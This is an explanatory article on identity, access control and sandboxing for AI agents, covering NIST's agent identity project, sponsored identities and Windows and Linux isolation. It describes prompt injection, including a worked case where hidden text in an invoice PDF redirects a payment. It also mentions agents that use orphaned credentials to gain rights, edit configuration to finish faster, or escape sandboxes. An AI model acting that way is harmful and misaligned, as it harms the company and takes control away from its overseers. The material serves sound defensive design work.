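# Identity, permissions and accountability for AI agents in computing systems

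## What it means for an AI agent to be a principal

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what on a machine or network. For half a century, its designers have mostly had in mind people, who log on, and programs, which do what their programmers wrote. An AI agent fits neither description well. It is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, using tools, with limited supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, defines agents in much the same way and considers how ordinary identity mechanisms should apply to them.

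A language model only produces text. A conventional program sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, such as "read the mailbox" or "make a payment". The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs to give it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. So when an agent opens a file, the request to the operating system comes from an ordinary process, running under an account that somebody chose, perhaps without noticing.

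Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its registry and management service for agents, between the service's launch in May 2026 and mid-November. The registry also covers agents from other companies' platforms, including Salesforce's and Amazon's. The figure counts registrations, so it does not show how many of these agents do any work on a given day.

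The word "principal" has two meanings that are easy to confuse when discussing agents. In the law of agency, a principal is the person for whom an agent acts. In computer security, a principal is any party that a system can recognise and grant rights to. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, still the source of much of the field's vocabulary, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and thus as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". An AI agent can be a principal in the security sense.

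Being a principal means only that the system has a name for the party, can attach rights to that name and can record it in a log. It does not imply personhood, and principals have never matched people one to one. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user who guards against mistakes by doing everyday work under an extra principal that has no access to valuable files. They also imagine a database that can be changed only when all the members of a committee agree to use a shared principal. They still expected there to be a person behind the principal who is accountable for what the program does. For an AI agent, that party is the sponsor, the named person or organisation accountable for the agent's identity and access.

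### From a password to an open file

Take an accounts clerk who logs on to a Windows computer in the morning. The clerk types a password, and the system compares it with a record in its security database. This step is authentication, which means establishing who or what is making a request. The password is a credential: data that proves an identity or a right. If it matches, the system produces an object that holds an identifier for the clerk's account, identifiers for the groups the account belongs to, and a list of special privileges. According to Microsoft's *Access Tokens*, a reference page for programmers, every process that runs on the clerk's behalf has a copy. (Windows calls the object an access token, a name it shares with the short-lived credentials that programs present to online services.)

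The clerk now starts a spreadsheet program and tries to open a file of supplier payments, and the program requests read and write access from the operating system. The file has an access control list, whose entries each allow or deny certain rights to a user or a group. The system looks for entries that match the identifiers in the token. Microsoft's *Interaction Between Threads and Securable Objects* explains that the rights add up, so if one entry lets the accounts group read and another lets the clerk write, the clerk's program can do both.

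According to Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*, the system checks the entries in a file's access control list in order. It refuses the request as soon as an entry denies any of the requested rights to a user or group in the token, and allows it once the entries have granted all of them. If it runs out of entries first, it refuses. A file with no list at all is open to everybody. Authorization is the process of deciding whether a party may do what it asks to do.

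The check uses the clerk's account, the clerk's groups, the rights requested and the list on the file. It doesn't depend on which program made the request or why, so a game or a virus would get the same answer as the spreadsheet. A program therefore normally has all the rights of the person who starts it. The same is true on Linux, where a new process gets copies of its parent's user and group identifiers, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*. So an agent that the clerk launches from the desktop can open whatever the clerk can open. Windows lets one program create a token with fewer rights for another, but someone has to set this up.

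Many programs, such as an overnight backup, run with nobody logged on. Administrators give such a program a service account, which belongs to the program instead of a person, and the file check works as before. This arrangement is tolerable because a backup program does the same thing every night, so someone can read its code, or watch it for a week, and list the rights it needs.

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that agents break the assumption that a user or a service comes with known privileges. They add that an agent can outlive its process, which may restart or move to another machine while the agent's task continues. They propose making the agent itself a principal, with limited authority and a defined beginning and end. A separate account is one way to do this.

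### Two old principles and a compiler

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for designing protection, and two of them matter most for agents. Least privilege means that a party should hold only the rights its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a right. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect because the rights may have changed since.

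The clerk's spreadsheet program follows complete mediation fairly well but least privilege poorly. The system checks access when the program tries to open a file, but a program that needs one file could open thousands. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and offices have tolerated this violation for decades, largely because spreadsheet programs do not try to open other files.

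Checking every request still leaves a gap, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files anywhere in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. One day a user named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

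The operating system correctly identified the program making each request and applied its rules as designed. But the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and it had no way to specify which one to use for each file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that somebody tricks into using its own rights on behalf of a person who lacks them.

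The engineers tried to fix the security hole by adding a command that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but they soon found that some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also grew until Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write them down.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may have access to the object named on it. The user would give the compiler a ticket to write to the output file instead of a file name, and a user who may not write to the billing file would have no such ticket for it. Hardy was not a neutral judge, since he was an architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system was based on capabilities. The Windows check described above still uses lists. But the idea has returned with agents, and Sharma and Shah want them to hold capabilities with explicit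 limits on scope, parameters and time.

### What agents change

Programmers fix the order of operations in a conventional system, whereas an agent chooses the order as it runs, based on text it gathers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a particular recipient. The assistant could process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another party, which the assistant may not be allowed to do even if it is allowed to read them. Completing a task therefore doesn't show that an agent stayed within its authority.

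Zhou and Zhang distinguish between permissions, grants and approvals, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A permission is one specific operation that the policy allows. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive step. An agent may have a tool available without having any of these.

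Least privilege becomes awkward as a result. Nobody can list the rights a job needs without knowing how the agent will do the job. If the grant is too narrow, the agent gets stuck halfway, and if it is generous, the agent is in the position of the clerk's spreadsheet, except that an agent may well go looking for other files. Booth and colleagues put this to the public as an open question in February 2026. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still soliciting comments. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for "super intelligence", is the term some US government pages now use for AI.)

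Agents also receive their instructions and their data in the same text. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) traces many earlier security holes to the same mixing of data with commands. One is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where plain data, such as a customer's name, should go. The equivalent for language models is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. In Schneier's example, an email assistant receives a message addressed to the assistant itself, ordering it to forward other messages. A human secretary would find this odd, but the model may comply because the message reaches it as the same kind of text as its owner's instructions. An attacker can type such text to the agent directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a document or web page for the agent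 to fetch.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but is harder to prevent. A programmer can make a database treat an entry as data whatever it contains. But according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a language model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and researchers are working on defences that try to add one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that the attack may never be "totally mitigated".

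The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", like Hardy's compiler at Tymshare. If anything, the agent is the harder case. The compiler's programmer had built in the right intentions, and the compiler lacked only a way to express them, but a hostile email can change what an agent is trying to do. Capabilities would still limit which files or accounts such an agent could touch, but they would not stop it from using a valid capability for the wrong purpose.

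An agent may also start or call subagents to do part of a task. Some systems create them without continuous human intervention, according to TechInformed's report on the joint guidance on agents that six national cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026. The notice from CISA (2026), one of two US agencies among the six, lists privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks. Both risks follow easily from the file check. A subagent that starts as an ordinary child process inherits all its parent's rights, including any it doesn't need for its part of the task, and a log that records only the account cannot show which of the two acted. A subagent with its own credentials is another principal to track. It may also keep working after its parent has changed the plan, as Zhou and Zhang point out.

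### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an invoice agent to pay its suppliers. The agent handles 40 invoices a day. It reads the mailbox that suppliers write to, compares each invoice with its purchase order, and pays if they match, up to €2,000 per payment and €20,000 a day. A subagent extracts the text from attached PDFs. The finance manager is the agent's sponsor.

Forty payments at the €2,000 limit would total €80,000, but the daily limit of €20,000 allows only ten of that size. The agent can pay all 40 invoices in one day only if they average €500 or less. By setting these limits, the company has accepted that it could lose €20,000 a day until somebody notices. The limits cap the loss only if they are stored where the agent cannot change them.

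A PDF then arrives with a false notice in tiny white type that the supplier has changed banks and should be paid at a new account. The subagent extracts the notice with the rest of the text, as it is meant to. The invoice agent receives it in the same text as the finance manager's instructions and pays €1,900 to the new account. The payment system approves the payment because the principal is known, the credential is valid and the amount is under the limit. Someone with no right to the company's funds has moved them by using a program that has that right, much as the Tymshare user did with the billing file.

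What an AI agent can access depends on the account it runs under. If it runs as the finance manager, it can open any file the finance manager can, including payroll, and the log will attribute its actions to the finance manager. A subagent that extracts text from a PDF needs only to read that file and return the text. If it ran as an ordinary child process, it would also inherit the agent's rights to the mailbox and the payment system, which is risky because it opens documents from strangers.

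## Deciding whether an agent gets an identity of its own

The company with the invoice agent has to choose an identity for it, and that choice determines whose name appears in the log when money goes missing. The agent could use a person's login, share a service account with other agents, or have its own identity tied to a sponsor. It could also have an identity with no owner, though this is more likely to happen by accident than by choice.

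Four questions help compare these options. Does the log show whether the agent or a person acted? Can the company withdraw the agent's access without locking a person out? Can the agent's rights be narrower than the person's? Who is accountable for what the agent does?

### Four identities for the invoice agent

Letting the agent use a person's login takes the least work. The agent signs in to the mailbox and the payment system with the finance manager's user name and password. If it then pays €1,900 to a fraudster, the log shows a payment by the finance manager. An investigator cannot tell from that entry whether the manager, the agent or a password thief made the payment. A manager who had paid a friend's company could therefore blame the agent.

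The manager can stop the agent by changing the password, although a session that is already open may continue for a while. In an emergency, an administrator is more likely to disable the account, which also locks the manager out during a fraud investigation. The agent's rights are a bigger problem. A finance manager has to make payments well above €2,000, so the payment system cannot cap the manager's account at that amount. The cap would have to go into the agent's software or instructions, and the payment system would still accept any payment from the agent that the manager could make.

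Suppose the company also has an agent that reimburses staff expenses and another that reminds customers to pay, and that all three agents share a service account. The log now shows that a program made the payment, but not which one. Disabling the account doesn't affect the manager, but it stops the reimbursements and reminders too. The account needs enough rights for all three jobs, including access to employees' bank details, so an attacker who uses a malicious PDF to take over the invoice agent can reach those as well. The daily payment limit has to cover both invoices and expenses. Unless the company has appointed an owner for the account, nobody in particular is accountable for it.

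The trouble here comes from sharing the service account. If only the invoice agent uses the account, and the account has a sponsor and limits suited to that agent, the agent already has its own identity.

When the invoice agent has its own identity, the log identifies it separately from the finance manager, and the company's records list the manager as its sponsor. An administrator can disable the agent without interrupting the manager's work, and a clerk can pay the day's 40 invoices by hand. The payment system can enforce the per-payment and daily limits on the agent alone, but somebody has to set them. An administrator in a hurry could instead copy the manager's rights to the new account. The log would be clearer, but the agent would still have all the manager's rights.

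An identity without an owner can seem to work just as well for months. Suppose the finance manager leaves and nobody takes over as sponsor. The agent still has its own name, its limits still apply and it still pays 40 invoices a day. People notice the missing sponsor only when a supplier complains about a missing payment, or when the agent needs a change to its limits and nobody has the job of deciding. The agent cannot take on the sponsor's responsibility itself. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) gives the abstract of an article in which Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that AI systems cannot bear responsibility in their own right because they lack legal personality.

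| Identity of the invoice agent | Does the log distinguish it from a person? | Can the company cut it off without locking out the manager? | Can its rights be narrower than the manager's? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finance manager's login | No | Only by changing the manager's password; disabling the account locks out both | No | The manager, even for payments the manager knew nothing about |
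| A service account shared by three agents | Yes, but it does not show which agent acted | Yes, but all three agents stop | Yes, but they must cover all three jobs | Unclear, unless the account has an owner |
| Its own identity, with a sponsor | Yes | Yes | Yes, if somebody sets them | The finance manager |
| Its own identity, with no owner | Yes, if the identity is marked as an agent's | Yes, but nobody has the job of noticing the need | Yes, but nobody has the job of reviewing them | Nobody |

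A sponsored identity is clearly the best of the four for an agent that spends money, but its advantage is smaller for an agent that tidies the manager's own notes while the manager watches.

### NIST's case for separate identities

The most extensive public discussion of this choice has been about NIST's project on agent identity. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They wanted access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent to specific users, so that somebody stays accountable for it. They left much of the design open, asking whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware or to one organisation, and how to bind it to the identity of a person who approves a step.

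The project deals with agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. This covers the invoice agent but probably not an agent that a supplier sends to argue about a late payment, because Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors. That number doesn't show how many respondents agreed. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has since released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.

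By August 2026 the team had taken a firmer position on separate identities. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based on the comments and talks with industry, recommends treating agents as "first-class entities". Each would have its own identifier, credentials and rights, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

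NIST's main argument against shared credentials is that they undermine accountability. A shared password defeats authentication because the system can no longer identify who is attempting a transaction. This matters most where an organisation needs non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny having done something. NIST gives financial transactions and the sharing of health information as examples. The finance manager who blames the agent for a payment is repudiating it, and under a shared login the company has little evidence of who made it.

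For the same reason, NIST objects to running an agent under the user's own account on a local computer, and it adds that such agents are hard to list in a central register. The problem is worse for consumer services. A shop that receives a customer's password from the customer's agent may not be able to tell the agent from the customer, and the standards that would help are at an early stage.

People share passwords with agents anyway because it is easy, and NIST concedes that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path" for consumers. A commenter from Atsign, which has a product in this area, wrote under the post that each of these bad habits was "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon".

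The NIST post does not offer figures showing that companies with separate agent identities lose less money. The argument about logs hardly depends on such figures, because two parties who share a login appear in the logs under one name. The post offers only expert opinion on whether separate identities prevent much harm in practice.

Other governments give similar advice. In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies published guidance that recommends building each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, as TechInformed reports. Singapore's framework also recommends a unique identity for each agent. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, the identity should be linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department.

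These links do not have to lead to a named person. NIST would let an agent be bound to a system, and Singapore would let it be linked to another agent or to a whole department. A company could follow either recommendation and still find, after a fraud, that the invoice agent belongs to "Finance". It is safer to also require that the chain of links end with a named person, and that the company name a replacement when that person leaves.

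### Treating an agent like an employee

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI models with a company's staff. He proposes treating models as insider risks, the term security teams use for people who already have legitimate access. He argues, without assuming that models are malicious, that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He also argues that companies have spent decades learning how to handle such actors, which they do by establishing who each one is, limiting what each may do, logging what happens and containing the damage.

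Nadella wants companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The controls on what a model can access should sit outside the model, and a company should be able to reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's own account of it. An authorised person should also be able to stop a model mid-task. The company can stop the invoice agent much more cleanly if the agent isn't logged in as the finance manager.

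Microsoft's Satya Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026). Microsoft sells a registry for agents, so it stands to gain if companies take this advice. But these practices are much older than the product, and a company can follow them with another firm's tools.

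The comparison with employees works well for access but less well for conduct. A clerk who receives an odd request to change a supplier's bank details may telephone the supplier, and knows that helping a fraudster could lead to dismissal or prosecution. The invoice agent isn't deterred by the risk of losing a job. A company can also switch the agent to a newer model while keeping the same account, limits and name in the log, which is like giving a clerk's badge to a different person. The new model may respond differently to the same PDF, so the identity record should include the model version, and a change of model should prompt the sponsor to review the agent's rights.

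### Identity is not authority

Knowing an agent's name does not establish that it should be doing what it is doing. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies made this objection in a comment on NIST's August post, citing his own response, "Identity Is Not Authority". He wants systems to check each consequential action against a recognised source of authority before it happens, and to refuse the action if they cannot establish one. Another commenter pointed out that an agent may change tools, call another agent or find a different route to its goal. Each authorisation along the way can be valid even though the agent has moved far from what the person originally allowed.

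In the invoice example, giving the agent its own identity would not have stopped the fraudulent €1,900 payment, which passed every check. The agent's name in the log could even slow the investigation. According to TechInformed, the six agencies warn that when an attacker manipulates a trusted agent, the action runs under the agent's identity, so the audit log may look legitimate.

The objection is correct, but it is not a reason to choose the other options. Under the manager's login, the same PDF could have triggered a much larger payment. A separate identity lets the company set a limit for the agent, which reduces the loss. NIST treats overly broad access as a problem that remains after an organisation has adopted modern identity systems. Asking a person to confirm every step does not solve the problem either, because people click "allow" without thinking, which NIST calls consent fatigue.

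Some respondents want an agent's identity to include more information. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of how safely it behaves. The group would require agents to have a certificate of behavioural safety before acting in sensitive settings, and would link the scheme to insurance. The certificate might help a buyer choose between two invoice agents. But it would describe how an agent performed in past tests, and the fraudster's PDF may not resemble anything in them, so the company would still need the €2,000 limit.

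### What an agent's name can reveal

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Heather Flanagan, a writer on digital identity, gives several reasons for identifying agents. People may want to settle who is liable when an agent overspends. A service may want to deal with agents more efficiently than with people, or to keep out malicious requests. Some businesses have commercial reasons, since an agent that compares prices never sees their advertisements. These purposes require different information, and some may not require identifying the agent at all.

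Her main worry is the privacy of the person behind the agent. Websites already track people, but an agent's requests can disclose more than a list of pages visited. An airline might learn from browsing records that a person looked at some flights. The instructions to that person's agent could reveal that the traveller has a medical condition, has little money and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site could combine their records. Leaving the person's name out of the identifier would not prevent this, because any service that knew the name could share it with the others.

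This is a serious objection to giving each agent a single public identifier. It is a weaker objection to giving agents their own identities at all because, as Flanagan also points out, a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without knowing who granted it. An agent could use a different identifier with each service, while its operator keeps a private record linking those identifiers to a sponsor. Investigators could then trace a harmful action through the operator. This arrangement depends on the operator keeping good records and handing them over only for good reason.

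The invoice agent raises few privacy problems with suppliers, who already know which company pays them and do not need to know the finance manager's name. Inside the company, employees' personal agents raise more, because the logs of their document searches and letter drafts will record in detail what each employee was trying to do. A company that names those agents for security should decide who may read the logs, and for what purpose.

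### Blame and upkeep

An agent with its own name is also easy to blame. "The invoice agent paid it" may be a true statement, but it can end an inquiry too early. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists an owner's denial of responsibility for their agent's actions among the threats that an identity scheme has to withstand. IMDA, the authority that wrote Singapore's framework for agents, warns that the number of parties involved over an agent's life cycle can diffuse accountability. In the invoice example, these might be the finance manager, the administrator who set the limits, the company that sold the agent and the developer of the model.

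The usual remedy is to name a sponsor, and Nadella says bluntly that a model provider's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility. But naming a sponsor can also misplace blame. If the finance manager cannot lower the agent's limits, see its log or switch it off, naming the manager as sponsor mainly protects everyone else from blame. A company should therefore give the sponsor those powers along with the title.

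Somebody also has to manage all these separate identities, and judging by the size of Microsoft's registry, there may be many millions of them. Each identity has credentials that someone could steal, and each can outlast its purpose. NIST notes that an agent pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain extra rights. A forgotten account is therefore a danger even after its own agent has stopped running.

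How much work this takes depends on what counts as one agent. Participants in a recent session at the IETF, which develops internet standards, discussed the difference between a piece of software and a particular running copy of it. Flanagan says the field has not always drawn this distinction precisely. If the company created a new identity for each invoice, at 40 invoices a day and 250 working days a year, it would create 10,000 identities a year, or 20,000 if the subagent that reads the PDFs also got a new one each time. Access could then expire with each invoice, but only automated software could create and delete identities that quickly.

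Giving the invoice agent a single lasting identity and recording a number for each run in the log would be much easier to manage, and the log would still show which run made which payment. If the PDF subagent had a separate identity, the finance manager would have two identities to manage.

For larger numbers of agents, the six agencies recommend a trusted registry. Radiant Logic, a vendor that argues for such registries, quotes the guidance as telling organisations to "periodically reconcile the registry against the live set of agents". An administrator who does this will find entries for agents that no longer run, which can be deleted, and running agents with no entry, which somebody has to explain. The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from the registry. This gives staff a strong reason to register their agents, but legitimate work may stop if the registry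 has errors or goes offline.

### Identifiers without a central registry

A registry works if everyone who uses it trusts whoever runs it. That trust is reasonable to expect inside a company, but agents that trade with strangers on open networks may have no authority they all trust. For these settings, some researchers propose decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a format standardised by the web standards body W3C.

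An agent's operator can create an identifier for it without a central office having to issue one. The operator generates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and creates the identifier from the public key. Anyone who has the identifier can look up a short document containing the public key, often on a blockchain. The agent proves that it controls the identifier by signing a message with the private key, and the other party checks the signature against the public key.

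Ramil and colleagues argue that central issuance suits agents badly because operators can copy and retire them at machine speed, across platforms that do not trust one another. Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) have some support in the policy debate. According to the blogger jcmunera, the May guidance lists DIDs as one way to give an agent an identity, and astral100 (2026), in a response to NIST's concept paper, asked that the project include them.

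DIDs are easy to create, which is also a weakness. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. One person could then manipulate a market with a swarm of agents that look independent. Blocking one identifier would achieve little, since the attacker could make another. An attacker could also build a good reputation with one model, then secretly replace it with a malicious one under the same identifier.

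Ramil and colleagues therefore combine the DID with three other kinds of evidence: a fingerprint of the model, which ties the identity to particular software; a record of the agent's behaviour over time, intended to reveal a substituted model; and a signed, time-limited delegation that binds the agent's actions to a responsible human. Many companies would find it hard to check the fingerprint themselves, because they rent models over the internet and never have the files.

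The delegation does the most to establish who is responsible, and it turns an ownerless identity back into a sponsored one. A decentralized identifier (DID) alone shows that the same key holder has returned, which may be enough for a small trade that settles at once but not for someone who may later need a refund.

The company with the invoice agent would gain little from a DID today, since its own directory of accounts already serves as a trusted registry. That could change if suppliers began sending agents to submit invoices and negotiate payment dates. The company would then need to know which supplier was responsible for each identifier, and would need confirmation from someone it trusted, such as a supplier whose signature it already had on file.

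## Choosing the account and the container an agent runs in

Besides giving the invoice agent its own identity, the company has to decide where to run it. The finance manager could start it on an office PC, an administrator could install it on a server, or the company could rent a cloud computer and wipe it after each invoice. This choice determines which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach when something goes wrong.

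### Five degrees of separation

An agent that runs under the user's own account can open the user's files and can usually read the clipboard, take screenshots and use websites where the user is already logged in. If the agent has a separate account, ordinary access lists restrict it as they would a colleague who shares the computer. A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, can be much more restrictive than an account. It can confine one process and its children to a single folder and a single network address, even if the account they run under has wider rights.

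Accounts and sandboxes on one computer normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system that carries out every file and network request. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may escape from its sandbox or take over another account. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a control program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine must also defeat the hypervisor to reach the computer underneath.

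Running the agent on a remote computer keeps it off the user's machine, and resetting that computer removes whatever the last task left behind, including malicious text. Without a reset, a false notice about bank details that the agent saved in its notes on Monday could still affect a payment on Friday.

| Where the agent runs | What this blocks | What still gets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
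| The user's own account | Only what the user may not do either | The user's files, screen, clipboard and open web sessions | Nothing to set up |
| A separate account | The user's private files and, in a separate session, the user's desktop | Files and programs open to all users, and usually the whole network | Somebody has to share each folder |
| A sandbox | Files, programs and addresses that are not on its list | Misuse of anything on the list, and attacks on the kernel | The agent stops if the list omits something it needs |
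| A virtual machine | The same, plus most attacks through the kernel | Shared folders, network services and rare attacks on the hypervisor | Memory, start-up time and a second operating system to update |
| A remote computer, reset after each task | The same, plus anything an earlier task left behind | Payments already made and data already sent | Rent, copying files back and forth, and lost evidence unless the logs leave first |

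None of the options in the table limits what the agent may do inside somebody else's system. *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a guide for developers from CodeReport Global, explains that one sandbox can stop a process from reaching a file or an address but cannot control whether a logged-in GitHub or cloud account may change something remotely. Even on a freshly wiped computer, the invoice agent could pay €1,900 to a fraudster if it had a valid credential for the payment system.

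### Agent accounts in Windows

Windows has supported separate accounts for decades, but people rarely create one for a program they run on their own computer. In October 2025 Microsoft announced a feature that would create one for an AI agent. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, which operates applications by clicking, typing and scrolling. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a standard account for the agent and an "agent workspace", which gives the agent its own desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop.

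A user can share a folder with the agent's account the same way they would with a relative's or coworker's account. Agents that integrate with Windows must also be signed by a trusted source, so that Microsoft can revoke and block those that misbehave.

The feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer. An agent can then request read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. With this access, an agent that follows a malicious instruction could alter or delete files as well as copy them. Many office workers keep most of their files in these folders.

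At first, a user could keep agents out of the six folders only by switching off the whole feature. Later preview builds added a settings page for each agent, with the choices "allow always", "ask every time" and "never allow", which apply to the six folders as a group. A manager who wants an agent to read the purchase orders in Documents must therefore give it access to the other five folders too, including Downloads and Pictures, or move the orders to another folder and share only that one.

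Agent accounts can also access any folder that all authenticated users can access, such as public user profiles, and by default they can use any application installed for all users. If someone has saved a payroll spreadsheet in a public folder, the agent can open it.

Microsoft warns that models may hallucinate, and that prompt injection through a document or on-screen content can lead an agent to send out data or install malware. One of its stated goals is for users to approve every request for their data and every action an agent takes. The "allow always" option is hard to reconcile with that goal, although without it users would probably develop consent fatigue.

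The preview's known faults show some effects of having a second user on the machine. Windows would not sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and a person shutting down the PC might see a warning that someone else was still using it. On some company computers, management profiles for agent accounts remained after the agent closed.

Microsoft's support page, last updated in December 2025, still calls the feature an experimental preview. By June 2026, Microsoft was treating separate accounts and sessions as one option within a broader system, described in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026).

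### Microsoft Execution Containers and cloud PCs

The broader system is Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which became generally available on 7 October 2026. A developer writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations a piece of work needs, and MXC starts the work inside a container that enforces the policy. The agent cannot change the policy, so it cannot grant itself more access. The developer can put the whole agent in the container or only the riskiest part, such as code the model has just written.

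Microsoft's launch announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent has to change the site's source files and may need to read the live server's configuration. Even with no attacker involved, it might break the site by editing the configuration to finish faster. A policy that makes the configuration read-only should block the edit if the agent attempts it.

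The same policy format works with several types of container. Process isolation is light and fast, and GitHub's command-line coding agent uses it for model-generated code. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's clipboard, desktop and input devices, much like the 2025 workspace. A micro-VM is a small virtual machine for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code. Microsoft justifies this extra barrier by citing research on the growing ability of language models to escape from sandboxes.

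These containers differ in maturity. Four days after the release, CodeReport Global reported that Microsoft listed process containers for Windows 11, macOS and Linux, but still called micro-VMs experimental. MXC can also use Linux containers on Windows. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that administrators can disable these containers or restrict them to software images from approved sources.

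The preview's history is a reason for caution. As of August 2026, Microsoft warned in the documentation that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some of the policies the software generated were too permissive. On Windows, the preview could not yet exclude a particular path or filter network traffic by host. Microsoft said it would fix the permissive policies before wider release, and version 1.0 followed about two months later.

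General availability means Microsoft considers the product ready for customers. It does not show how hard the containers are to escape from. CodeReport Global advises developers to test the rules on the exact system they will use. Developers should also check that nobody has left MXC's diagnostic audit mode on, because it disables the sandbox's security.

The tools for managing MXC across a company arrived later than MXC itself. At launch, Microsoft said that Windows would "soon" use Entra, its identity service, to help tell an agent's activity from a person's. In *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Millward (2026) reported a similar promise for Intune, which companies use to manage their PCs. On 20 November, in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, Nair (2026) described Intune policies for MXC that Microsoft was introducing. A developer can build an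 agent on MXC now, but an administrator who wants to require MXC across an office should first check which controls have reached the company's PCs.

Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a PC in Microsoft's cloud, which the customer manages through Intune. Microsoft described it as generally available in June 2026, with MXC support still to come. If an attacker takes over the agent, the customer can delete the cloud PC without touching anybody's own computer. However, each task starts on a clean PC only if someone arranges to replace the PC between tasks. Otherwise, a malicious file from one task may still be there during later ones.

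### Building blocks on Linux

On Linux, an administrator can combine several parts to get similar kinds of separation. Giving the agent its own user ID has much the same effect as giving it a separate Windows account. Namespaces change what a process can see. In its own mount namespace, a process can see only the folders somebody has placed there. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside until somebody adds one.

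Seccomp, the Linux system-call filter, limits which requests a process can make to the kernel. An administrator can use it to forbid rarely needed requests, such as mounting a disk, which leaves an attacker less kernel code to search for flaws. The filter can check the type of request and its raw numeric arguments, but not a file name. It can therefore stop a process from opening any more files, but it cannot block a payroll file while allowing an invoice.

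Landlock can make that distinction. A program gives the kernel a list of folders and the rights it needs in each, and the kernel then restricts the program, and any processes it later starts, to that list. The program does not need administrator rights to do this, and it cannot lift the restriction afterwards. Newer versions can also restrict network connections by port number, but nearly all secure web traffic uses port 443, so opening that port lets an agent reach every website. To limit an agent to particular sites, the administrator has to send its traffic through a proxy that checks each destination.

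These parts fail in different ways, so an administrator who uses only one can easily leave a gap. An agent with its own user ID may still upload every file it can read. An agent without a network connection cannot upload files, but it can still delete them.

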